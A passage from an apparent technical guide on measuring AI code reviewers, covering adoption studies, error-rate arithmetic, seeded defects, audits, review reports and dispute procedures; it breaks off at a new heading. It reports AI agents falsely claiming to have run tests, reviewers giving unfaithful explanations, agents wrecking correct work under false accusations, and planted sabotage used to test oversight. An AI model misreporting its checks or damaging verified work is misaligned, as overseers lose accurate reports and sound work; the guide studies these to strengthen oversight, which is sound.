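But the AI reviewers made more than three times as many suggestions as people did. Authors adopted about 14,600 suggestions from AI and 14,500 from people. For defects alone, they adopted roughly 5,500 from AI and 330 from people. However, authors had to deal with five unused AI suggestions for every one they adopted.

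Authors may ignore a bot more readily than a colleague whose approval they need, so a low adoption rate doesn't mean that most of the bot's suggestions were wrong. Zhong and colleagues examined 383 unadopted AI suggestions that had received a reply. Of these, 28.7% were incorrect and 16.4% were unnecessary, but in another 24.0% someone had fixed the problem differently. The sample excludes suggestions that nobody answered, and most conversations that an AI started ended after its first comment. Some comments from human accounts may also have been written with AI.

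Adoption probably also depends on how selective a reviewer is, since authors acted on about half the comments from OpenAI's more sparing reviewer.

*From Code Review to Code Critique* (Maddila, Rashik and colleagues, 2026) compares the subjects of AI and human review comments at Meta. Best practices accounted for 30.8% of the AI comments and 7.2% of the human comments. Security accounted for 2.0% of the AI comments and 19.1% of the human comments. The comparison is unfair to the AI because the human sample contained only comments that had led to a change, while the AI sample included comments whether or not they had.

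In a separate sample of AI comments that engineers had acted on, 46.1% were about correctness and 20.1% about security, much like the human sample. An owner could therefore probably reduce the noise by telling the AI reviewer to prioritize those subjects. The reviewer might still miss most security problems, since these counts don't include defects it never commented on.

AI reviewers also lack knowledge that a project's developers take for granted. *Philosophical Dispositions as Behavioral Constraints for AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) categorized 156 findings that human reviewers made and an AI system missed. Of these, 34% depended on conventions of that codebase, and another 14% were matters of style. The system was not designed to look for either, so these figures don't show whether an AI could learn to find them.

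### Which questions to keep for people

These results support a division of labour by type of question, but they support some parts of it better than others.

| Question | Who should answer it | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Do the text, the figures and the code agree, and are the statistics sound? | The AI reviewer, with a person confirming important findings | Fairly strong for scientific papers |
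| Does the code contain defects? | Tests first, then the AI reviewer | Strong that AI finds real defects, but no support for treating a clean review as proof |
| Is anything missing? | The AI reviewer may suggest gaps, but a person compares the work with the criteria | Moderate, because AI made opposite mistakes in two kinds of work |
| Does the work follow the conventions of the project or field? | Someone who knows them | Moderate, because several studies agree but rely largely on expert comments and the researchers' own sorting |
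| Does the work solve the right problem, and should it exist at all? | The owner | Weak as evidence of what AI can't do, but the answer depends on the owner's aims |

The scientists' praise supports the first row, and so does a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 found most of the numerical errors that Zubeldia and colleagues had planted. People often skip checking code against a paper because it is tedious, so an AI reviewer can be useful there even if it is no better than a careful expert.

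The row on conventions may change as owners write more of them down. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at Microsoft and surveyed 2,590. One developer worked in a repository with more than 22,000 projects, where an AI may never learn a particular project's conventions. The group of strategies that developers rated most helpful included documenting such unwritten knowledge for AI tools. The researchers did not measure whether this documentation made AI reviews more accurate.

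Developers already seem to be moving towards the questions in the last row. In the same survey, 71% of respondents said their reviews had shifted towards matters such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. More than half (56%) said they now spent more effort checking that a change addressed the right problem. But Newman and colleagues found that developers shifted partly because they had too much code to read closely, so the shift isn't evidence that the new division of work catches more problems.

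A better model might learn to predict what an owner wants, which could quickly raise the scores on trivial and unwanted rules. The owner would still have to say whether the prediction was right. For these questions, Yang and colleagues suggest that the reviewer gather the relevant background and ask the maintainer a specific question instead of giving a verdict. They have not built such a reviewer. For the Jitsi file, it could show the maintainer where the project already records its dependencies and ask whether agents need a second list.

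## Measuring the reviewer and acting on the results

How often a reviewer is right depends on the implementer, the kind of work and the reviewer's instructions, so an owner can't take their own reviewer's error rates from published studies. Reading its comments is also a poor way to judge its accuracy. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested nine AI reviewers on 174 pull requests that had each introduced a known bug. Gemini Code Assist, a commercial product, found only 8.1% of the bugs, although AI judges rated 78% of its comments as useful. The best reviewers found about a third of the bugs.

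The owner has to measure the reviewer directly by testing it on a labelled set before it starts work, planting known defects in the work it reviews, auditing random samples of what it accepts and rejects, and investigating the defects it misses.

### Why a better implementer makes rejections less reliable

Suppose an implementer hands in 1,000 changes, of which 10% are defective. The reviewer has a defect catch of 0.80 and an over-rejection rate of 0.10, and it never abstains. Later the owner upgrades the implementer, after which only 2% of its changes are defective. The reviewer stays the same.

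| | 10% defective | 2% defective |
|---|---|---|
| Defects caught | 80 | 16 |
| Defects missed | 20 | 4 |
| Acceptable changes rejected | 90 | 98 |
| Share of accepted work that is defective | 2.4% (20 of 830) | 0.5% (4 of 886) |
| Share of rejections that are right | 47% (80 of 170) | 14% (16 of 114) |

Accepted work is now safer, but six out of seven rejections are wrong. People may get used to this and start overruling rejections without looking. If they do, the 16 real defects are accepted along with the 98 good changes, and the reviewer no longer provides any protection, even though its catch and over-rejection rates haven't changed.

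*Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) reports that about 90% of the alarms from static checks at the Chinese company Tencent were false, and that each false alarm took 10 to 20 minutes to inspect. The first column has 90 false rejections alongside 80 real defects, and inspecting the false rejections at Tencent's rate would take 15 to 30 hours. The second column has 98 false rejections alongside only 16 real defects, and inspecting the false ones would take 16 to 33 hours. Tencent has a second person re-examine every alarm that the first dismissed as false, which guards against careless dismissals but takes more time.

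For 47% of rejections to be right again, the reviewer's over-rejection rate would have to fall from 10% to about 1.8%. The 14% may be optimistic, because it assumes that the reviewer still catches 80% of defects, and a better implementer may leave only those that are harder to catch. If the reviewer caught 50% of defects, only 9% of rejections would be right.

### A labelled test set before use

A labelled test set is a collection of work whose quality the owner already knows. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) provides five such sets for research on scalable oversight. One contains medical exam questions, two contain maths and science problems, one contains programming problems, and one contains arguments about law, surgery and Lojban. The answers are long, and experts have checked whether each is correct or flawed.

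In the medical and argument sets, the flaws are mistakes that older GPT models made on their own. In the other three, GPT-4 inserted errors into correct solutions. People reviewed the altered maths solutions, and experts reworked most of the science ones until the error was subtle enough to mislead a non-expert with internet access. The researchers ran tests on the programming solutions to confirm that each inserted bug broke the program.

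Most of the flawed answers come with a description of what is wrong, so a researcher can check whether a reviewer rejected an answer for the right reason. On one of the science sets, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini at telling correct solutions from flawed ones, but much worse at identifying the error. A rejection for the wrong reason may lead the implementer to change something that already worked.

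Models from early 2025 already did as well as human experts on most of *FindTheFlaws*, so a high score on it is weak evidence that a current reviewer is good. It is more useful to an owner as a template for their own test set of correct and flawed work, with a note on each flaw.

When testing a reviewer, it is easy to forget to include correct work. Zhou (2026), in *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance*, tested the reviewer in a system whose AI agents write tools for analysing X-ray data. Zhou planted 65 defects and also submitted 69 changes without a planted defect, as controls. Automatic checks stopped 18 of the defects. The reviewer, GPT-5.6 Sol, rejected 46 of the other 47, but it also rejected 40 of the 69 controls, which a test using only defects would not have shown.

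Most of the reviewer's objections to the controls were about real weaknesses, usually tests that covered too little. Whether those rejections were errors depends on what the owner wanted, so the owner should decide before measuring the reviewer whether poor test coverage is a reason to reject work. The reviewer's score of 46 out of 47 planted defects may overstate its ability, because 11 of the defects copied errors it had objected to in earlier work. When Zhou tried eight models as the reviewer, they caught between 31 and 46 of the 47 defects and rejected between 0 and 40 of the controls.

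A test set should also be as hard as the real work. If the owner runs tests before the review, the reviewer will mostly see defects that the tests missed. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) collected 90 Django patches that had passed a benchmark's tests. By a stricter standard, 55 of the patches were wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 67% of the wrong patches at its low effort setting and 45% at high. Two smaller Claude models accepted at least 45% at every setting.

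These results are much worse than Zhou's, though the reviewers had different instructions and 32 of the 55 wrong patches are debatable, because the issue may not have required what the stricter test checked. All 270 reviews by Opus cost $23.30, so most of an owner's expense in running a test like this will be in labelling the cases.

A dozen test cases give only a rough estimate of how many defects a reviewer catches. *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) reports an audit in which an AI found 10 of 12 seeded defects, or 83%, with a 95% confidence interval from 55% to 95%. If the reviewer in the running example caught 80 of 100 defects, the interval would be narrower, from 71% to 87%.

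Running the same few cases again shows how consistent a reviewer is, but an owner who wants a better estimate of how often it catches defects needs more cases. Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, compared versions of an AI code reviewer on eight cases, with three runs of each. One version found the planted defect in 22 of 24 runs and another in 14. If the runs were independent, a gap that large would arise by chance less than 2% of the time. When Kwon accounted for the 24 runs covering only eight cases, the figure rose to about 6%.

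### Seeded defects during use

A test set becomes less useful over time because the work changes and the owner may adjust the reviewer's instructions until they suit those particular cases. Seeding measures the reviewer on current work. Someone puts a defect into a copy of a change that a person has already checked, then submits the copy for review among the ordinary changes. For example, they could replace a correct `isinstance(value, bool)` with the faulty `value in (True, False)` from the Django guard.

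The person who seeds the defects must keep a list of them that the reviewer can't see, and make sure no seeded copy enters the project, even if the reviewer approves it. Some submissions should be unaltered copies, for the same reason Zhou used controls.

The reviewer's reasons for rejecting a seeded change also matter. Zhou's reviewer rejected 58% of clean changes, so we would expect it to reject more than half of the seeded ones even if it noticed none of the defects. Zhou had a language model read the stated reasons, and it judged that 44 of the 46 rejections had named the planted defect.

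In the running example, one seeded change for every 20 ordinary ones would give 50 seeded changes per 1,000 ordinary ones. If the reviewer caught 40 of them, the 95% interval for its catch rate would be 67% to 89%, which is wide but still narrow enough to detect a large drop in the catch rate.

The main weakness of seeding is that planted defects may differ from natural ones, as Recchia and colleagues note about their own data. Swapping two variables in a finished program creates a different kind of error from an implementer's misunderstanding of the request, which the reviewer may share. Real defects that escaped review in the past are therefore the best models for new seeds.

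An owner who worries about sabotage can plant examples of it too. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan et al., 2026) proposes telling an AI to subvert the work in a sandbox, for example by inserting a backdoor, and counting how often the usual oversight catches it. This shows whether the reviewer can detect sabotage, but not whether the implementer would attempt it unprompted.

### Random audits of accepted and rejected work

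In an audit, a human re-examines a random sample of real work in full. The sample has to be random because an owner who audits only suspicious-looking changes learns nothing about defects in the rest.

If the owner audits 150 accepted changes and finds no defects, the true defect rate could still be above zero. At a defect rate of p, the chance of drawing 150 sound changes in a row is (1 − p)^150, which falls to 5% when p is about 2%. The owner can therefore say with 95% confidence that no more than about 2% of accepted work is defective. This upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of audits. Lowering it to 1% takes about 300 audits without a defect, or 150 hours of work at half an hour each.

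One defect among the 150 would raise the bound to about 3.1%. In the first column of the example, 2.4% of accepted work is defective, so the owner would expect to find three or four defects and would have less than a 3% chance of finding none.

A low defect rate in accepted work doesn't prove that the reviewer is good. With the improved implementer, only 2% of accepted work would be defective even if the reviewer accepted everything. To find out what the reviewer contributes, the owner must audit rejections as well as acceptances. Without that audit, nobody may ever learn that the reviewer rejected a sound change, because the implementer rewrites it.

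Suppose the owner audits half of the 170 rejections in the first column and confirms 40 defects, which suggests 80 in all. They also audit a fifth of the 830 acceptances and find 4 defects, which suggests 20 in all. The estimated catch is then 80 / (80 + 20), or 80%. But because the estimate of missed defects is based on only 4 findings, the true catch could be anywhere from roughly 60% to 94%. Seeded defects give a more precise figure for the same effort, while audits measure the defects that actually occur, so an owner needs both.

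### Correcting the reviewer's count

An owner may also want to know how good the implementer is, and the reviewer's rejections are the obvious place to look. In the first column it rejected 17% of changes, but only 10% were defective. The count is wrong because it includes good changes and leaves out missed defects:

share rejected = defect rate × catch + (1 − defect rate) × over-rejection

Solving this for the defect rate gives

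defect rate = (share rejected − over-rejection) / (catch − over-rejection)

In the example, this gives (0.17 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10), or 10%, which is correct. The formula also works when the reviewer abstains, as long as abstentions stay in the denominators of both rates. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for medical screening in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for AI judges.

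The owner has to estimate the catch and over-rejection rates from labelled cases, and errors in those estimates affect any result based on them. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, the judge catches 70% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones and 70% of all answers. Getting a 95% interval narrower than 10 percentage points then takes about 200 labelled cases, even with unlimited verdicts from the judge.

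That is far too wide when defects are rare. With the improved implementer, the reviewer rejects 11.4% of changes, and the formula correctly gives a defect rate of 2%. If the owner had measured over-rejection as 8% instead of 10%, the formula would give 4.7%, and if they had measured 12%, it would give a negative number.

The correction also becomes unreliable when the reviewer is weak, because the catch rate minus the over-rejection rate, known as Youden's J, is then close to zero. In Guo and colleagues' study, GPT-4.1 with unchecked notes had a J of 0.07, so an error of one percentage point in the share rejected would change the estimated defect rate by 14 points.

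Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a further problem with reusing error rates. The correction can still work when the implementer changes if the judge's mistakes depend only on whether the work is correct. But when Gemma 4 31B judged answers to biology questions, its J was 0.53 for one model's answers and 0.18 for another's. The second model was an earlier Gemma, but favouritism towards its own family can't fully explain the gap, because Mistral Large showed a similar one as judge. In one comparison, applying the judge's error rates for one model to both models produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse.

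An owner who wants to know whether a new implementer is better than the old one should therefore label some of each one's work.

### When the auditor is wrong

Lee and colleagues treat the human's label as the truth, but human auditors also make mistakes, and the defects they miss raise the bound that an audit can support. If an auditor notices only 80% of defects, 150 audits without a finding support a bound of about 2.5%, not 2%. If the auditor notices half, the bound is about 4%, and the owner needs 300 audits without a finding to get back to 2%.

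False alarms by the auditor distort the result the other way. Suppose the auditor re-examines all 830 accepted changes, notices 80% of the 20 defects and wrongly faults 2% of the 810 good changes. The auditor would then report 16 real defects and about 16 false ones. The accepted work would appear to be 3.9% defective instead of 2.4%, making the reviewer look worse than it is. A second person should therefore confirm any defect the auditor reports, preferably with a test.

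Errors like these are common in difficult work. For the medical questions in *FindTheFlaws*, two clinicians each chose an answer, typically after about half an hour. On 97 of the 319 questions, neither chose the official answer. Recchia and colleagues set those questions aside because they couldn't tell whether the clinicians or the answer key was wrong. When three expert developers labelled 60 AI reviews for Pereira and colleagues, agreement between pairs of them ranged from 0.48 to 0.75, where 1 is complete agreement.

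Rechecking a label only when the reviewer disagrees with it makes the reviewer look better than it is, as Shen and colleagues explain. Any label that changes turns a disagreement into an agreement, while a wrong label that the reviewer agreed with stays in place. They rechecked all 90 of their labels and changed 11. Eight patches went from wrong to correct, mostly because the test had required a detail that was not in the issue. Three went from correct to wrong because the patch did not handle an input that the official fix did.

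An owner without time to recheck everything can recheck a random selection, including cases where no one disagreed. The auditor should record a judgment before seeing the reviewer's verdict, and can also be given work with a few deliberately planted defects. Audits and rechecked labels won't reveal defects that the auditor and the reviewer both tend to miss, which is a reason to keep looking for defects after the work is in use.

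### Tracing the defects that escaped

Some defects are discovered only when a user reports them. The owner can then find the change that caused the defect and check what the reviewer said about it. Pereira and colleagues built their benchmark in a similar way. They started from bug fixes, searched the project's history for the earlier change that had last touched the repaired lines, and used that change as the review task. They could use only 174 of 500 bugs, after excluding those that an AI judged impossible to spot in the code and those that couldn't be traced to a single pull request. Omissions may be especially hard to trace, because there may be no faulty line to look up.

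Once the owner has the original review, they can look for the step that failed. Perhaps no acceptance criterion covered the case, the reviewer did not have the relevant file, or someone dismissed a problem the review had flagged. Each of these needs a different fix, and replacing the reviewer would help with few of them. The owner can then add the case to the test set.

Chan and colleagues propose doing this systematically for AI research, in what they call oversight effectiveness retrospectives. For each of a random selection of AI outputs, such as pull requests or data analyses, a company would record:

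- whether a human reviewed it, in what way, and how much an AI helped
- what defects it had and how severe they were
- whether each defect came to light during review, after review but before use, or in use

The company would then report the share of outputs with defects and the time it took to find them, broken down by severity. Comparing outputs that had different kinds of review would give some idea of what each kind achieves. But the riskiest work probably gets the closest review, so a simple comparison could make close review look ineffective.

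Chan and colleagues rate the feasibility of this as low to moderate. Reasonable people can disagree about what counts as a defect in a scientific paper, and a defect may take years to surface. The number of known defects also depends on how hard people look. If users reported only 5 of the 20 defects that escaped in the running example, the reviewer would appear to have caught 80 of 85, or 94%. Finding few or no escaped defects is therefore weak evidence that a reviewer works, although any that are found can show that it has failed.

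Bodkin and colleagues object that retrospectives examine what has already happened and set no level at which a company has to stop. Both objections are fair, but an owner can address the second by adding their own thresholds.

### Which findings are worth a person's time

An owner can't set a threshold for wrong rejections without deciding what they cost. Trębacz and colleagues give a formula for the value of a comment from OpenAI's code reviewer:

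P(correct) × C(saved) − C(verification) − P(incorrect) × C(false alarm)

P(correct) is the chance that the comment is right, and P(incorrect) is the chance that it is wrong. C(saved) is what a correct comment saves, C(verification) is the effort of checking it, and C(false alarm) is the additional harm if it is wrong. Suppose a correct comment saves 100 minutes, checking takes 10, and a false alarm wastes another 20. If p stands for P(correct), the comment's value in minutes is 100p − 10 − 20(1 − p), or 120p − 30, so it breaks even when p is 25%.

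In the running example, the same reviewer went from saving time to wasting it because the implementer got better. These figures count each rejection as one comment. With the original implementer, 47% of rejections were right, so the average rejection saved about 26 minutes, and all 170 saved 75 hours. With the improved implementer, 14% were right, so the average rejection wasted about 13 minutes, and all 114 wasted 25 hours.

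The result depends heavily on how much time catching a defect saves. If each one caught saved 1,000 minutes, the break-even chance would be about 3%, and the rejections would still be worth checking. An owner might therefore want to see every suspected problem in a payment system but only the near-certain ones in a personal notebook. Trębacz and colleagues note that a correct comment about a typo in such a notebook can have negative value.

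How much a false alarm matters also depends on who has to deal with it. In Zhou's system, a rejection goes back to the AI that wrote the code, which usually revises it and tries again. Zhou chose the strictest of the eight models, reasoning that a false rejection adds only one more attempt and one more review. But when Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the code, 3 of 10 trials used all five attempts with an objection still unresolved and produced nothing.

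OpenAI chose to make its reviewer's comments reliable before trying to find more defects, because people stop using a noisy tool. Under the formula, though, any comment with an above-break-even chance of being right adds value, even if the reviewer is unsure. In the example, withholding a comment with a 40% chance of being right loses an average of 18 minutes.

Kwon points out that when a reviewer filters its findings more strictly, its precision rises, but the report doesn't show what it dropped. The owner can have the withheld findings logged and include some in the audits.

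### Consequences set in advance

The owner should decide in advance what will follow from a bad result, because someone who depends on the reviewer to keep up with the work will have a strong reason to explain the result away. Bodkin and colleagues take this approach in their proposed audits of human understanding. A failed audit pauses the affected work until the people responsible fix the problem. Repeated failures suspend their authority to release anything and require them to withdraw affected releases. The threat of such penalties won't deter an AI reviewer, so the consequences of a bad result for a reviewer have to protect the work directly.

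A set of rules for the running example might look like this:

| Result | Consequence |
|---|---|
| 8 or more defects in 150 audited acceptances | The reviewer may no longer accept that kind of work, and someone re-reviews its recent acceptances |
| Fewer than 25% of rejections are right | The owner changes the reviewer's instructions and tests it again |
| 70 or fewer of 100 seeded defects caught | The owner looks for a replacement |
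| A new model or new instructions for the implementer or the reviewer | The reviewer has to pass the test set again before its acceptances count |

The limits have to allow for chance. When 2.4% of accepted work is defective, 150 audits will turn up 8 or more defects only about 3% of the time, so the first rule would rarely apply to a reviewer that is working as expected. If the reviewer's catch rate fell from 80% to 40%, 6.9% of accepted work would be defective, and the rule would apply about four times in five. A limit of 5 defects would detect the decline more often but would also apply regularly when nothing had changed. Similarly, a reviewer with a true catch rate of 80% has only about a 1% chance of catching 70 or fewer of 100 seeded defects.

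One missed defect is rarely a reason to replace a reviewer, unless the defect is serious or reveals a whole class of errors. Zhou's reviewer let one planted defect through in the main test, but rejected the unchanged package both times it was reviewed again in later runs.

Narrowing the reviewer's authority is usually the quickest response. The owner can do it the same day, and for only one kind of work. New instructions take longer to assess. The owner should set aside part of the test and use it only to confirm a change, since instructions adjusted to fit known cases may do worse on others. A replacement reviewer has to pass the same test, including the controls, or the owner may exchange a reviewer that misses defects for one that rejects everything.

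Work the reviewer accepted remains in use after the reviewer loses its authority, so a person or a different model should re-review what it has accepted since it last passed a test. The re-review can start with the kind of defect that revealed the problem. After the Django failure, for example, the owner could search every accepted change for `in (True, False)`, which takes seconds, before deciding how many of the other changes to read again.

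The owner should test the reviewer again when the implementer changes, using fresh cases from the new implementer, even if the reviewer stays the same. The owner should also retest after changing the reviewer's settings, since Opus 5.5 accepted many more wrong patches at low effort than at high. With some products, the owner can't see when the model changes. For instance, Google doesn't disclose which model runs Gemini Code Assist. An owner who uses such a product should repeat the test on a fixed schedule.

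## Review reports, disputes and records

An owner who knows a reviewer's error rates still can't tell whether a particular verdict is right. To judge that, the owner needs a written report of what the reviewer examined and found. The owner also needs a way to settle findings that the implementer disputes, and records that show how a wrong acceptance happened.

### What the reviewer hands over

A review report should contain:

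- the verdict
- each requirement, with the evidence that the work does or does not meet it
- the checks the reviewer ran, with the exact commands and their output
- what the reviewer did not check
- the exact version of the work it examined
- the reviewer's model, settings and instructions

A review report has to include the output of the reviewer's checks because agents sometimes misreport them. In *AgentLens* (2026), 13 of 32 reviews of coding agents' work found claims of testing that were overstated or impossible to verify. For example, some agents claimed that a build had succeeded when they hadn't run one. These agents were writing the code, but an AI reviewer could make the same false claims.

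Reviewers also run little code. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) found that review agents spent 75% of their turns reading and searching and only 8% running code. In one task from Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers, every model approved a faulty condition. A code comment and the description of the change both stated the intended behaviour, and the models treated these statements as proof that the code was correct. A review report should therefore separate what the reviewer observed from what the implementer wrote.

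The evidence for a requirement should describe how the code behaves. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) found that coding agents were wrong in 5.5% of their claims about the task, 13.5% of their claims about existing code and 14.7% of their predictions about the changed code. Only about one in nine of the faulty claims named a wrong or nonexistent function or file, so a report can name real functions throughout and still misdescribe what they do.

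The owner also needs to know that the review took place, so an empty, incomplete or crashed review should count as no review. *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents* (Xu and Chen, 2026) describes software that has one company's model review the work of another's. In simulated tests, an earlier version of the software counted a review as complete when only 1% of the input had reached the reviewer, as long as a clean-looking verdict came back. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026) reports a similar fault in a small experiment with maths problems. A usage limit cut off 29% of one reviewer's replies, and the software counted the empty replies as acceptances. After Tanveer shortened the input and repeated the reviews, 16% of that reviewer's replies were still unusable and still counted as acceptances.

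### A report on the Django patch

A report on the faulty Django guard could look like the one below. The reviewer's details and the commit numbers, which identify saved versions of the project, are invented.

| Item | Content |
|---|---|
| Verdict | Reject |
| Version examined | Commit 7c41e0 (the complete patch), based on commit a93f52 |
| Requirement 1: any value other than True or False raises an error | Not met. The string "yes" raises an error, but the integers 1 and 0 do not. |
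| Requirement 2: True and False work as before | Met, as far as the existing tests show |
| Check A | `python -c "print(1 in (True, False))"` printed `True` |
| Check B | Ran a query with `__isnull=1` on the patched code. Expected an error, but the query ran normally. |
| Check C | Ran the existing tests for this lookup. All passed (full output attached). |
| Not checked | Databases other than SQLite |
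| Question for the owner | Should projects that already write 1 get a warning before Django starts raising an error? |
| Reviewer | Model R, September version, high effort, review instructions no. 4. It had the request, the patch and the repository, but not the implementer's summary. |

Anyone with Python can repeat check A in a few seconds, and check B shows that the problem affects Django itself.

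A report like this is useful even when the verdict is wrong. If the reviewer had accepted the patch after trying only strings, an owner who knows Python might notice from the list of checks that the reviewer hadn't tried a number.

### Why explanations deserve less weight

The reviewer's explanation for its verdict is only its own account. It may make false claims about the work, or give a reason that isn't what produced the verdict.

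In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) had five older models judge short programs without running them, and collected 4,190 explanations the models gave for rejecting correct programs. In 48% of these, the model claimed that the logic was wrong, often without giving an input on which the program would fail. In another 14%, the model invented a requirement.

Asking AI reviewers to explain their verdicts often made them reject more correct programs. On one set of programs, GPT-4o rejected 26% of the correct ones when it gave only a verdict, 59% when it also had to explain, and 73% when it had to propose a fix as well. It also stopped accepting faulty programs, but it had accepted only 2% of them when giving a verdict alone. Two of the five models rejected slightly fewer correct programs in that set when they had to explain. Instead of a general explanation, an owner could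 ask for an input that makes the program fail, since the implementer can run the program on it to check.

An explanation is faithful if it reports what determined the answer. Researchers often test this by adding a hint to a question and checking whether the model mentions the hint when it changes the answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young's own test of 12 open-weight models found rates from 40% to 90%. Based on a keyword count, the models acknowledged the hint about 88% of the time in their reasoning before answering, but only about 29% of the time in the answer itself. An owner who reads only the final report would miss most of these admissions.

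AI judges can also give reasons that omit what influenced their verdicts. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) had six older models choose the better of two answers, each with a made-up label such as a date. On factual questions, swapping the labels "1950" and "2025" shifted GPT-4o's rate of choosing the first answer by 30 percentage points, yet its reasons never mentioned the dates. Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 235B mentioned the dates in about half of their reasons, but the labels influenced them at least as much. *The Silent Judge* (2025) had already reported that such labels shift verdicts without appearing in the judges' reasons.

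A model can follow a hint or a label without reasoning, so these experiments may understate how faithful explanations are in a careful review. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites 2025 research in which written reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to do the task. A reviewer that has to trace a value through several functions may therefore report its reasons more accurately than one that picks the better of two answers.

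For the Django patch, it hardly matters whether the explanation is faithful. Even if the reviewer rejected the guard for a reason it didn't mention, the owner can check for themselves that the guard still accepts 1. Faithfulness matters more when the owner has nothing to re-run, for example when a reviewer calls an analysis unconvincing. The owner can then use the reviewer's reasons as suggestions about where to look, but shouldn't treat them as evidence. A verdict without checks may be worth very little even on code. When Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, asked coding agents whether an implementation was correct, the agents were right only 53% of the time.

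### When a false finding damages good work

A wrong rejection can waste time and can also lead the implementer to change work that was already correct. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested how readily agents do this in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*. They built 365 tasks in six areas, including coding, web services and financial transactions. In every scored run, the work was correct at the start, and the agent had either just finished it or inherited it with records that supported it.

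Then the agent saw a claim, in a message, a document or its own notes, that the work had caused some problem. The claim didn't include a remedy, and the evidence that would have disproved it was on systems the agent couldn't reach. The right response was to leave the work alone and ask for that evidence.

In one task, an infrastructure manager blamed a website's approved security certificate for an error. No replacement was available, and removing the certificate would make secure connections impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged this and removed it anyway, while three other models kept it and asked the provider to check. The researchers measured damage by replaying what would happen next. In this task, that meant 60 connection attempts, all of which fail without the certificate.

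The table shows results for seven of the 14 models, all running in Claude Code. Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest damage rate of the 14, and MiniMax-M2.7 had the highest.

| Model | Accepted at least some blame | Damaged the work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 8.7% | 19.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 17.0% | 23.4% |
| Grok 4.5 | 29.0% | 27.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.0% | 48.2% |
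| Qwen3.5-9B | 68.7% | 60.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 51.8% | 60.1% |

In 59% of the runs in which Opus 5 damaged the work, it had already cited the evidence supporting that work. Opus 5 also damaged work it had just finished more often (24%) than work it had inherited (15%), and an implementer under review has usually just finished the work. The four models with the worst overall scores showed the opposite pattern, damaging inherited work more often.

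These rates don't apply directly to code review. None of the accusers was an AI reviewer, and the researchers deliberately chose accusations that the agent could not check, whereas an implementer can often check a reviewer's claim by running a test.

Tanveer's experiment is closer to an ordinary review, though very small. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the implementer, answered 100 olympiad maths problems and got 52 right. A reviewer accepted or rejected each answer, and the implementer could revise a rejected answer once. When the same model reviewed its own answers, it rejected 18 of the 52 correct ones. The implementer kept 15 of these and changed the other 3 to wrong answers.

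A different reviewer, gpt-oss-20b, caught 56% of the wrong answers, compared with 85% for self-review, but rejected only one correct answer. The implementer had 64 right answers after gpt-oss-20b's reviews and 58 after self-review, though that difference could be due to chance.

In Tanveer's experiment, the implementer spoiled one in six of the good changes that the reviewer rejected. At that rate, a reviewer can cause as many defects as it catches. In the earlier example with the improved implementer, the reviewer caught 16 defects and wrongly rejected 98 good changes. Revising those 98 would introduce about 16 new defects. A second review could find most of them, but only if the reviewer examines the whole revised version and not just the implementer's response to the finding.

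An owner can measure this damage by keeping the rejected version and running the same tests on it and the revision. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) uses a similar approach, with separate counts of the programs that a review fixed and those it broke.

### A procedure for disputes

Mao and colleagues reduced the damage by requiring the agent to present new, independently checkable evidence before undoing or deleting verified work. For GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3 combined, the damage rate fell from 42% to 13%. A technical block on such actions, which lifted only when the agent cited such evidence or a user confirmed the action a second time, reduced it to 12%. But every accusation in the study was false, so the results don't show how often these measures would stop an agent from fixing a real defect.

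An owner could build the rule into a procedure like this:

1. The reviewer ties each finding to a requirement and gives a command or an input that shows the failure. If it can't, it raises the point as a question for the owner.
2. The implementer runs the check. It then either fixes the defect or contests the finding with evidence, such as a test result or a passage from the request. If it can't reproduce the failure, it leaves the work unchanged and reports that.
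3. The reviewer replies once, either withdrawing the finding or explaining why the evidence doesn't settle it.
4. If the two still disagree, the owner gets the original finding, both replies and the output of every check. Neither AI summarises the other's case.
5. Any revised version goes through a full review.

Running a check can settle a dispute about what the code does, but the owner must decide what it should do. For example, the implementer of the Django patch could argue that 1 is an acceptable value because it equals True in Python. The implementer and the reviewer would then agree about the output but disagree about whether it meets the request.

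The limit on rounds matters because an agent may give in to repetition. In another task from Mao et al., a coworker claimed that a policy capped a checkout service at 8 simultaneous connections. Opus 5 at first refused to lower the connection limit from 64 without seeing the policy. When the coworker repeated the claim and named a section of the policy, Opus 5 lowered the limit, although it still hadn't seen the policy. This brought back most of an earlier failure that the higher limit had fixed.

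A reviewer could likewise give in and drop a correct finding because the implementer objects confidently. It should therefore cite evidence when it withdraws a finding, and the owner should still be able to see withdrawn findings. Mao and colleagues tested only the evidence rule and the blocks, so the rest of the procedure is a proposal.

### Records for reconstructing a wrong acceptance

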